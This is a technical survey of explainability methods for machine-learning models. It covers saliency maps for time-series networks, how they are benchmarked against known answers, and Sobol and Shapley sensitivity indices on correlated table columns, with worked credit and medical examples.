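The baseline x′ represents an input without any signal and is often all zeros. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), which is 14 in this example. The method assumes that the baseline contains no signal and that the model behaves sensibly at every point on the path from x′ to x.

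Occlusion replaces a reading, or a whole segment, and records how far the model's score falls. It needs no gradient, so it also works on tree ensembles. It assumes the replacement is neutral and each reading affects the score independently. If two sensors carry the same information, replacing only one may not change the score.

| Sensor at time 3 | Reading | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
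|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

### Series with known answers

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated series in which they knew which readings were informative. Each sample had 50 variables and 50 time steps of random background. In most designs, they added 1 to a block of readings for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block could be in the middle, move between samples, or cover only a few variables or time steps. Combining ten designs with seven kinds of background gave 70 datasets.

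The study tested ten saliency methods on two kinds of LSTM, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer, and reported results only for networks that were more than 95% accurate. Precision was the share of the highlighted saliency that fell on informative readings. Recall was the share of the saliency on informative readings that was highlighted.

The choice of network affected these scores more than the choice of saliency method, and many maps were about as good as random ones. The methods usually found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every variable in them. The gradient column above shows one way this can happen, when a model mixes its variables early. That can't be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients and occlusion had the same problem in the experiments. Ismail and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

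The maps improved when the same data was processed in a different form. When an ordinary image network processed the whole grid of variables and time steps as a picture, its maps highlighted the informative block. A TCN's maps of handwritten digits were also readable when it received all 784 pixels as one long series, but not when it received them as 28 variables over 28 time steps. Ismail and colleagues warn against treating series as images just to get better maps, since this often makes the model less accurate.

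### Rescaling in two steps

The proposed remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores times and variables separately. In the sensor example, every row of the original gradient map is 1, 1, 5, 1. The first step sets all the readings at a given time to zero, recomputes the map and adds up the absolute changes. Zeroing the readings at time 3 turns three 5s into 0s, a total change of 15. Zeroing those at any other time gives a total change of 3.

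The second step looks only at times whose score exceeds a threshold, say 10, which leaves time 3. Blanking sensor A there lowers the total from 5 to 4, so three entries of the map fall by 1, a change of 3. Blanking B gives a change of 12, and blanking C gives 0. The final score is the product of the two:

| Sensor at time 3 | Time score | Sensor score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 45 |
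| B | 15 | 12 | 180 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 0 |

All other entries are zero, so the gradient map now singles out B, but this takes seven extra maps. For 50 variables and 50 time steps, the procedure needs 2,550 extra maps without a threshold. A faster version needs only 100, because it blanks each variable at all times at once. In the example, that version would give C a score of 45 at time 3, although C read zero.

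The rescaling works only if masking changes the saliency map. If a model's score is linear, its gradient is the same for every input, so rescaled gradient saliency is zero everywhere.

The table shows results for a TCN. The last column in each group is the average accuracy as the test masks more of the highest-scoring readings, so a lower figure means a steeper drop.

| Method | Middle block: precision | Recall | Accuracy | Moving block: precision | Recall | Accuracy |
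|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.9 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.0 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.9 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.1 |
| Rescaled gradient | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.2 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.0 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and Deep SHAP compares each neuron's activity with its activity on several baselines. Rescaling improved every score, but the maps were still poor. In the normal-sized versions of these datasets, more than 35% of the readings are informative, so picking readings at random would give a precision of roughly 0.35. If the table refers to those versions, even the rescaled map was hardly better than chance.

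### What to put in place of a reading

Both integrated gradients and occlusion need a value to stand in for a missing reading. Zero means a dry hour in a record of hourly rainfall, but a stopped heart in a record of heart rate. If sensor B in the example normally reads 4, the neutral value is 4. Occlusion with 4 gives B a score of 0 at time 3 instead of 12, and a score of −7.5 at time 4, where its reading of 1 is now the unusual one.

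Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, standardised their series first, so that zero is the average. This removes differences in units but causes other problems. Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so an average reading always scores zero, even if the model treats it as the decisive sign that nothing is wrong. The average may also be a value that never occurs, such as 50 for a pump that runs half the time at 0 and half at 100. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this objection to mean baselines, but also notes an advantage of choosing a baseline openly, which is that the choice makes clear which question the map is meant to answer.

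Other baselines have drawbacks too. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses random noise with the same mean and variance as real brain recordings, but this destroys the signal's patterns. For heart traces, a normal recording seems a natural baseline, but *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) points out that it may be misaligned with the recording being explained. If the beats fall at different times, subtracting one recording from the other produces large differences even when every beat has the same shape.

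A blanked segment may also be unlike anything the model has seen. A flat stretch in an electrocardiogram could look like a loose electrode, and the model's output may change for that reason rather than because the hidden beats mattered. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports the same problem in photographs, where the replacements that remove the most information also make the image unfamiliar to the model fastest. Ismail and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing replacements from the process that generated the background, which is possible only with synthetic data.

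Correlation between neighbouring readings makes it harder to say what the right map would be. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses a two-step series in which the second reading always equals δ times the first, and compares two forecasters:

f₁ = βx₂

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The bracket is zero for every real series, so the forecasts are identical. But the gradient of f₃ with respect to x₁ is −γδ, and all four gradient methods tested, including integrated gradients, gave x₁ a score above zero. FIT and WinIT replace a reading with a plausible value given the others. They scored x₁ at zero, which is correct by the paper's standard, but they also gave zero to the first reading in a different model that used it directly. The standard is debatable, because the bracket is no longer zero when the first sensor breaks, and an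 engineer who wants to know what happens then would be right to worry about f₃.

### Consistency and competing criteria

Researchers can still check whether maps behave sensibly without the true answer. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed the same short series near the start, in the middle or near the end of a longer window and filled the rest with noise. They trained the networks on all three versions and compared how the maps ranked the readings. The table shows the average agreement (Kendall's τ) for integrated gradients, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

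| Data | LSTM | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand | 0.852 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Wine | 0.918 | 0.052 | 0.107 |
| Italian power demand | 0.767 | 0.192 | 0.204 |

Moving the series almost completely reshuffled the ranking for the TCN and the transformer. The LSTM's high scores don't show that its maps were right. Balestra and colleagues noticed that the latest time steps tended to dominate, and a map that rises towards the end would give the same ranking wherever the series was moved.

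They also swapped pairs of variables and expected the saliency to move with them. That is a fair requirement only if the model was also trained on swapped data, since otherwise it treats one sensor's readings as another's. All the methods they tested fell short on consistency and robustness to some extent.

Mercier and colleagues compared 12 saliency methods on six datasets, using a convolutional network adapted from images. Methods that perturb the input, such as occlusion, gave more continuous maps that changed less when the input changed slightly. They also did better in a test that starts from a series of zeros and restores the highest-scoring readings first. Gradient methods were faster. In the abstract, Mercier and colleagues also report that gradient methods had lower infidelity, a measure of how badly a map predicts the effect of random perturbations, but in the results section they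 find neither group superior on that measure.

The rankings also depended on the data. On heartbeats, feature ablation, which replaces single readings with a baseline, needed 6% of the readings to restore 90% of the original predictions, while integrated gradients needed 11%. On hand gestures, ablation needed 26% and integrated gradients 12%. The test also favours ablation, because both the test and ablation measure the effect of replacing readings with zeros.

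### Checking a map when the truth is unknown

Researchers who generate synthetic data know where they planted the signal, but not whether the model uses it. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating such series, warns that a network may find a shortcut. For example, if a planted pulse raises the average and the software then standardises the series, the background shifts downwards, and a network could classify the series from the background alone. A saliency map that correctly highlighted the background would then fail the test.

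Deletion tests can be run on real data. The tester removes the highest-scoring readings and measures how far the model's accuracy or confidence falls. Unfamiliar inputs can cause part of the fall, so a steep fall doesn't necessarily mean that the map found the informative readings. In the middle-block results above, SmoothGrad caused a steeper drop in accuracy than Deep SHAP but had lower precision. *Signal or noise?*, a study of 12 methods and 90 electrocardiogram networks, also found the steepest drop with SmoothGrad. With 30% of the input perturbed, the networks ranked patients no better than chance, but this doesn't show that SmoothGrad's maps are the most accurate.

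In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted pulses, waves, trends and level shifts in noise. They scored gradient saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion both by deletion and against the known locations of the planted features. The average correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. Maps for one class scored better against the known locations in seven of eight datasets, while maps for the other class scored better under deletion in six. Part of the disagreement may arise because the network doesn't use the whole planted segment. It can detect a level shift from its edges, and a correct map would then leave out most of the segment.

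Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In the original version, the tester deletes the highest-scoring readings from all the data and trains a new model. If the map was good, the new model's accuracy should be low. On images, this test ranked many popular methods no better than random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) explains why that result can mislead. The new model can learn from redundant inputs that the old one ignored. It can also use inputs with large negative scores, which stay in the data because the test removes the highest scores first.

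One proposed test keeps the highest-scoring inputs, deletes the rest and retrains the model. *TimeSliver* (2026) applies this kind of test to time series and averages the accuracy of four retrained architectures. The result still partly reflects the data, because the new models may use the surviving readings in ways the original model never did. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since it requires a saliency map for every training series. Including perturbed series when training the original model takes less. Turbé and colleagues did this, according to *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer et al., 2025). Blanked segments then resemble the training data, but the model under study has changed.

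### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods score better on some of these tests, but none is reliable enough to overturn the main conclusion from 2020. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) adapts integrated gradients to time series. With a zero baseline, ordinary integrated gradients shrinks the whole series at once, so the relations between readings never change along the path. *TIMING* keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values, shrinks the others, and averages the results over many such choices. The intermediate series stay closer to real ones, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

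Jang and colleagues also argue that deletion tests had undervalued integrated gradients. If one reading raises the predicted probability by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, removing both together may change nothing, although both matter. They therefore remove readings one at a time and add up the sizes of the changes. On intensive-care records, when removed readings were replaced with zero, *TIMING* scored 0.597, ordinary integrated gradients 0.549, and ContraLSP, a method designed for time series, 0.051. When they were replaced with average values, *TIMING*'s lead over integrated gradients shrank to 0.007 (0.250 against 0.243), well within the margin of error.

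The new measure has its own weakness, because it rewards any order of removal that makes the output swing. A probability that goes from 0.9 to 0.5, back to 0.9 and down to 0.5 again changes by 1.2 in total, while one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 changes by only 0.8. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating between positive and negative readings can inflate the score.

On synthetic data in which the important variable changes over time, the order reversed, and ContraLSP (precision 0.970, recall 0.851) did better than *TIMING* (precision 0.926, recall 0.434). Ordinary integrated gradients had a precision of 0.918, so it seldom highlighted the wrong variable. This qualifies the 2020 finding, since the confusion between moments and variables is evidently not inevitable. However, the network and the data were different, and integrated gradients still missed many of the important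 readings.

*ShapeX* (2025) scores whole segments that have a characteristic shape instead of single readings. On synthetic data, it beat the second-best method by an average of 58% on a measure that combines precision and recall, though its precision was slightly lower. The paper also suggests that some older methods mostly flag outliers.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, derive the ground truth for saliency maps from the model instead of the data. They turned the outlines of artificial birds into time series, removed a part such as a wing, recomputed the outline and recorded the change in the classifier's output. A score of 1 means a map matches these changes perfectly. The best method on time series, which masks random stretches, scored 0.522. The best method on black-and-white images of the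 birds scored 0.380, so poor maps are not limited to time series.

On tables, gradient saliency scored 0.980. This near-perfect score is unsurprising, because saliency was compared with the effect of lowering a column by a hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. The series classifier was weak, with an F1 score of 0.63, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not run gradient methods on it. Each series had only one variable, so the experiment could not test for confusion between moments and variables.

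## Variance-based sensitivity analysis on correlated table columns

The mathematician Ilya Sobol developed variance-based sensitivity analysis in the early 1990s for numeric models with a modest number of inputs. It covers the whole range of inputs instead of one prediction. Researchers applied it to image classifiers much later, whereas they used saliency maps on images before time series.

Standard variance-based sensitivity analysis assumes that inputs vary independently. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) gives a typical engineering example, a ten-parameter model that predicts the stress in a material under strain. One parameter accounts for about 70% of the variance in the predicted stress. Some of the parameters have to obey constraints, so Francom and Nachtsheim chose ranges in which every combination is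 valid. A bank can't do this with its borrowers, because their incomes, debts and ages are correlated.

### First-order and total indices

Let Y be the model's output when its inputs X₁, …, Xₚ vary at random. There are two main Sobol indices for each input:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here E means the average, and X₋ᵢ means all the inputs except Xᵢ. The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the value of Xᵢ. The total index Tᵢ is the share that would remain, on average, if they learned the values of all the other inputs.

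With independent inputs, the total index Tᵢ is at least as large as the first-order index Sᵢ because it also includes interactions. For example, if Y = X₁X₂ and the inputs are independent with mean zero, knowing only one of them does not change the expected output, so both first-order indices are 0. But neither input can be ignored, because all the variance comes from their interaction and both total indices are 1.

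*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) describes a common way to estimate both indices by sampling. The analyst draws two tables of N random rows, A and B. For each input i, the analyst then makes a mixed table by copying A and replacing its column i with column i from B. For the model x₁ + x₂, if a row of A is (1, 2) and the matching row of B is (4, 0), the mixed row for x₁ is (4, 2).

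| Row | x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The A row and the mixed row differ only in x₁. Half the squared difference between their outputs is ½ · (6 − 3)² = 4.5. Averaging this quantity over all N rows and dividing by Var(Y) estimates T₁. The B row and the mixed row share only x₁, and half their squared difference is ½ · (6 − 4)² = 2. Subtracting the average of this quantity over all N rows from Var(Y) gives the numerator of S₁.

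The procedure needs N(p + 2) model runs. With N = 65,536, that is about 655,000 runs for a table with eight columns, but 201 million for a 32 × 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 inputs. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) considered Sobol indices impractical for a classifier of such images and used a local method instead.

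### Sobol indices on images

Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case*, ranked the 784 pixels of handwritten digit images with several sensitivity methods, then classified the digits using only some of the pixels. Accuracy was below 80% with the 84 highest-ranked pixels and below 60% with the 84 lowest-ranked. The total Sobol index gave one of the best rankings, but the older Morris method, which moves one input at a time by a fixed step, did better when only 84 pixels remained.

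Sadeghi and Matwin list 300 samples for the Sobol method, which is very few for 784 inputs. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so drawing each pixel independently over its full range produces valid images that look like static instead of digits. Correlation is therefore a problem for pixels as well as for table columns.

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, avoided both problems by using brightness, rotation and tilt as inputs instead of pixels. They varied these settings at random 1,000 times on one photograph of a weld and recorded how a defect classifier's output changed. They then fitted a sum of polynomials to the results. Each polynomial is uncorrelated with the others, so the squared coefficients directly give the Sobol indices.

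Tilt alone explained 37% of the variance, brightness 17% and rotation 11%. Interactions explained the remaining 35%. Tilt's total index, which includes its interactions with the other settings, was 0.69. In a second test, Bahr and colleagues photographed a car emblem at 100 combinations of rotation and lighting for a classifier used in BMW's factories. The interaction between rotation and lighting explained the most variance, at 40%, though the polynomials fitted these data less well.

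This works because the tester chooses the settings and can make them independent. The method is like a corruption benchmark that also shows which kinds of damage are worse in combination. Bahr and colleagues have not shown whether the indices for one photograph hold for others.

### Two columns with a correlation of 0.8

Suppose a credit model adds a borrower's income X₁ and savings X₂, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1:

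Y = X₁ + X₂

If the columns are independent, Var(Y) = 2 and each column contributes 1, so both indices are 0.5 for each column. Now suppose the columns follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the output rises:

Var(Y) = 1 + 1 + 2 · 0.8 = 3.6

Someone who knows X₁ can now predict part of X₂, whose expected value is 0.8X₁. The expected output is therefore 1.8X₁, and

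S₁ = 1.8² / 3.6 = 3.24 / 3.6 = 0.9

For the total index, suppose someone knows X₂. The variance left in X₁ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so

T₁ = 0.36 / 3.6 = 0.1

For any correlation ρ, the first-order index is (1 + ρ)/2 and the total index is (1 − ρ)/2. As ρ approaches 1, the first-order index approaches 1 and the total index approaches 0.

The first-order index measures how much of the score's variance income explains, including through its correlation with savings. The total index measures what income adds once savings are known. Both are correct, but an analyst could conclude from the first that income matters greatly and from the second that it hardly matters. The indices also can't be read as shares of the variance, since the two first-order indices add up to 1.8 and the two total indices to 0.2. An analyst who removed every column with a total index of 0.1 or less would remove both columns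 and lose all the information.

### Judging a model on impossible rows

Standard sampling draws the columns independently, so it returns 0.5 for both indices, rather than 0.9 or 0.1, whatever the correlation in the real data. The 0.5 values describe how the formula uses its inputs when they vary separately, which they seldom do in practice.

Independent sampling also produces rows unlike real ones. If income and savings have a correlation of 0.8, they differ by more than 2 standard deviations in about one real row in 640, but in about one in six when sampled independently. Some sampled rows are impossible, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience, or a loan whose instalment doesn't match its amount and term. The training data contains no such rows, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet they count towards the index as much as any others.

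Permutation importance has the same fault. It shuffles one column's values among the rows and measures how much the model's error rises. In the credit example, suppose the model predicts Y perfectly. Shuffling income replaces each X₁ with an unrelated value, which raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2 whether or not income and savings are correlated. But if the bank retrained the model on savings alone, the mean squared error would be only 0.36. Permutation importance measures how much this model relies on income, but greatly overstates how much the bank needs the income data.

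The total index and permutation importance are closely related. Under independent sampling, the total index averages half the squared change in the model's output from replacing one column. Vannucci cites work by Antoniadis and colleagues that established a theoretical connection between the two methods in random forests.

### Shapley effects

One remedy divides the shared information between the columns. The Shapley effect of a column is the average amount of variance it explains when added to a set of other columns:

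Shᵢ = average of [ v(u ∪ i) − v(u) ], where v(u) = Var(E[Y | Xᵤ]) / Var(Y)

The average covers every set u that leaves out column i, and gives equal total weight to each set size. In the example, income explains 0.9 of the variance when it comes first and 0.1 when savings are already known, so its Shapley effect is ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.5. Savings also get 0.5. Shapley effects add up to 1 even when columns are correlated, which is why Francom and Nachtsheim recommend them for dependent inputs.

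Because Shapley effects divide shared variance between correlated columns, a column the model ignores can have a positive Shapley effect. If the model used only income, savings would still explain 64% of the output's variance by themselves, because they predict income. Their Shapley effect would be ½ · 0.64 + ½ · 0 = 0.32. A bank therefore could not use this measure to show that its model ignores a sensitive attribute if the attribute is correlated with a column the model uses.

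Shapley effects also take a lot of computation. A table of 28 columns has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, sets of columns that leave out any given one. Analysts therefore sample the sets or use an emulator, a fast approximation of the model. In the stress example, an emulator fitted to 1,000 model runs gave almost the same Sobol indices as two million direct runs.

### Conditional sampling

Another remedy keeps rows realistic by drawing a column's new value from values that are plausible given the rest of the row. For a borrower with savings of 1, the method would draw income from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. Half the average squared difference between two such draws is 0.36, which gives the total index of 0.1 from the earlier calculation.

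Mazo (2026), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, builds a general theory on this idea that does not assume the columns are independent. Its sensitivity measures are zero for a set of columns exactly when the remaining columns determine the output with probability one. Whether a column matters thus depends on the data as well as the model. In a simplified version of Mazo's example, the output is x₂x₃ and the only possible pairs (x₂, x₃) are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The output is always −1, so neither column matters, although both appear in the formula.

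The measure applies to sets of columns because scores for single columns can mislead. If two columns are identical, either can replace the other, so each has a total index of zero, even though the pair may determine the whole output. In practice, the main difficulty is estimating the conditional distributions. With two normally distributed columns this takes one line of algebra, but with dozens of mixed columns the analyst needs a good generative model of the table, and its errors affect the indices.

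### Vannucci's method for observed data

Vannucci starts from a fixed set of records, such as a health survey, where nobody can rerun the real process with chosen inputs. The method fits a model to some of the records and uses the others to estimate two indices.

To estimate the first-order index of column i, the method sets that column to the same value x in every test row and averages the predictions. It repeats this for about 100 values of x and divides the variance of the averages by the variance of the ordinary predictions. Vannucci proves that the estimate converges to the true index if the columns are independent, the fitted model converges to the true relationship, and the outputs are bounded.

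Using observed data therefore does not remove the problem. Giving every person the same age, for example, creates the same impossible rows as independent sampling. Vannucci acknowledges that with dependent columns the estimate instead measures the variance of the column's average effect divided by the variance of the output. In the credit example, this ratio is 1/3.6, or 0.28, for each column. With a correlation of −0.8 it would be 1/0.4, or 2.5, which cannot be a share of the output variance because it exceeds 1.

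The table compares the measures on the credit example. In the last column, the model uses only income, and the scores are for savings.

| Measure | Sum, uncorrelated | Sum, correlation 0.8 | Unused column, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Total index | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Either index with independent sampling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
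| Vannucci's first-order estimate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 |

A score of zero for an unused column can be an advantage. In one of Vannucci's simulations, six background columns influence a seventh, and only the seventh affects the output directly. Each background column would have a first-order index of about 0.12 under the original definition, but the new estimate was close to zero for all six. The estimate for the seventh column should have been 1. It was 1.05 with boosted trees but 0.65 with a random forest, so the result also depends on which model the analyst fits.

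Vannucci's second index avoids impossible rows by retraining the model on random subsets of the columns, which leaves the remaining values in each row unchanged. It measures how much adding or removing a given column changes the prediction error. This shows how useful the column is for building models, but not how a particular trained model uses it. The index also can't be read as a share, since in a simulation with two columns correlated at 0.9, both had an index above 1.

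In survey data on the blood pressure of 4,178 people, age ranked first among eight columns on every measure. Its first-order estimate was 0.40 with boosted trees, 0.57 with a neural network and 0.64 with a random forest. The order of the other columns varied. With a random forest, sleep ranked fourth and total cholesterol seventh by the second index, but their scores were 0.017 and 0.013, too close for the order to mean much.

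### A neural network for diabetes records

Miao and Matveev applied standard Sobol indices to a small network that predicts diabetes from eight columns, including glucose, insulin, body mass index and age. The network has one hidden layer of ten units. They trained it on 500 patients and tested it on 200, where it was 82.5% accurate.

The indices settled as the sample grew from 128 to 65,536 points. Glucose, body mass index and age had the greatest influence on the output. Even for a network this small, the confidence intervals separated clearly only with large samples, which is another reason to doubt indices for 784 pixels based on 300 samples.

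Miao and Matveev then checked the ranking by retraining. A network trained on only glucose, body mass index, age and insulin was about 80% accurate, compared with about 69% for one trained on the other four columns. The records appear to come from a public dataset in which about 65% of the patients do not have diabetes, so 69% is only slightly better than always predicting "no diabetes".

The retraining supports the choice of columns, but not the exact indices. Miao and Matveev do not give the ranges they sampled for this network, which affect the indices. For example, if a model's output is the sum of two independent columns, doubling the range of one can raise its index from 0.5 to 0.8. They also do not discuss correlation between the columns. Their printed records include a 32-year-old who has had eight pregnancies and a 21-year-old who has had one. Independent sampling can combine them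 into a 21-year-old with eight pregnancies. Three of the five printed records have an insulin level of 0, which probably marks a missing measurement, and treating it as a real value distorts the range.

### Average sensitivity and the worst case

Miao and Matveev also suggest that sensitivity analysis can strengthen defences against adversarial attacks. It can point to columns worth protecting. In He and colleagues' example, attacks on another diabetes model raised a patient's glucose and body mass index values, two of the three columns that ranked highest here. But a low sensitivity index does not show that a column is safe, because the index is an average over many rows and an attacker needs to succeed on only one.

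Suppose a lender approves applications with a score above zero, where

score = X₁ + 5 if X₂ lies in a narrow band, and X₁ otherwise

Suppose an applicant's score is X₁, plus 5 if X₂ falls in a narrow band. X₁ has variance 1, X₂ is independent of it, and 0.1% of applicants fall in the band. The band adds a variance of 25 · 0.001 · 0.999, or about 0.025, so the first-order and total indices of X₂ are both only 0.025/1.025, or 2.4%. Yet an applicant with X₁ = −2 can turn a refusal into an approval by moving X₂ into the band, which raises the score from −2 to 3. A random sample of 1,000 rows would miss the band 37% of the time, and X₂ would then appear to have no effect.

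Columns with low indices can also be dangerous together, because small changes to many of them add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. If a model outputs the sum of 100 independent columns with equal variance, each column has an index of only 1%.

When columns are correlated, an attacker can sometimes exploit a column whose total index is exactly zero. If a model adds two columns that are always equal in real data, conditional sampling gives each a total index of zero, but an attacker who can raise one column without the other still raises the model's score. If nothing checks that the columns agree, independent sampling is the better guide to this attack, because it includes rows where the columns differ, as they would in the attacker's submissions.

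US guidance on validating bank models has become less specific about sensitivity analysis. The OCC (2011), a federal bank regulator, told banks to use it where appropriate and noted the value of varying several inputs at once. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced that guidance, sets no enforceable standards and does not mention sensitivity analysis. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024. Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management*, a consultancy summary, lists sensitivity analysis among the tests that firms should require.
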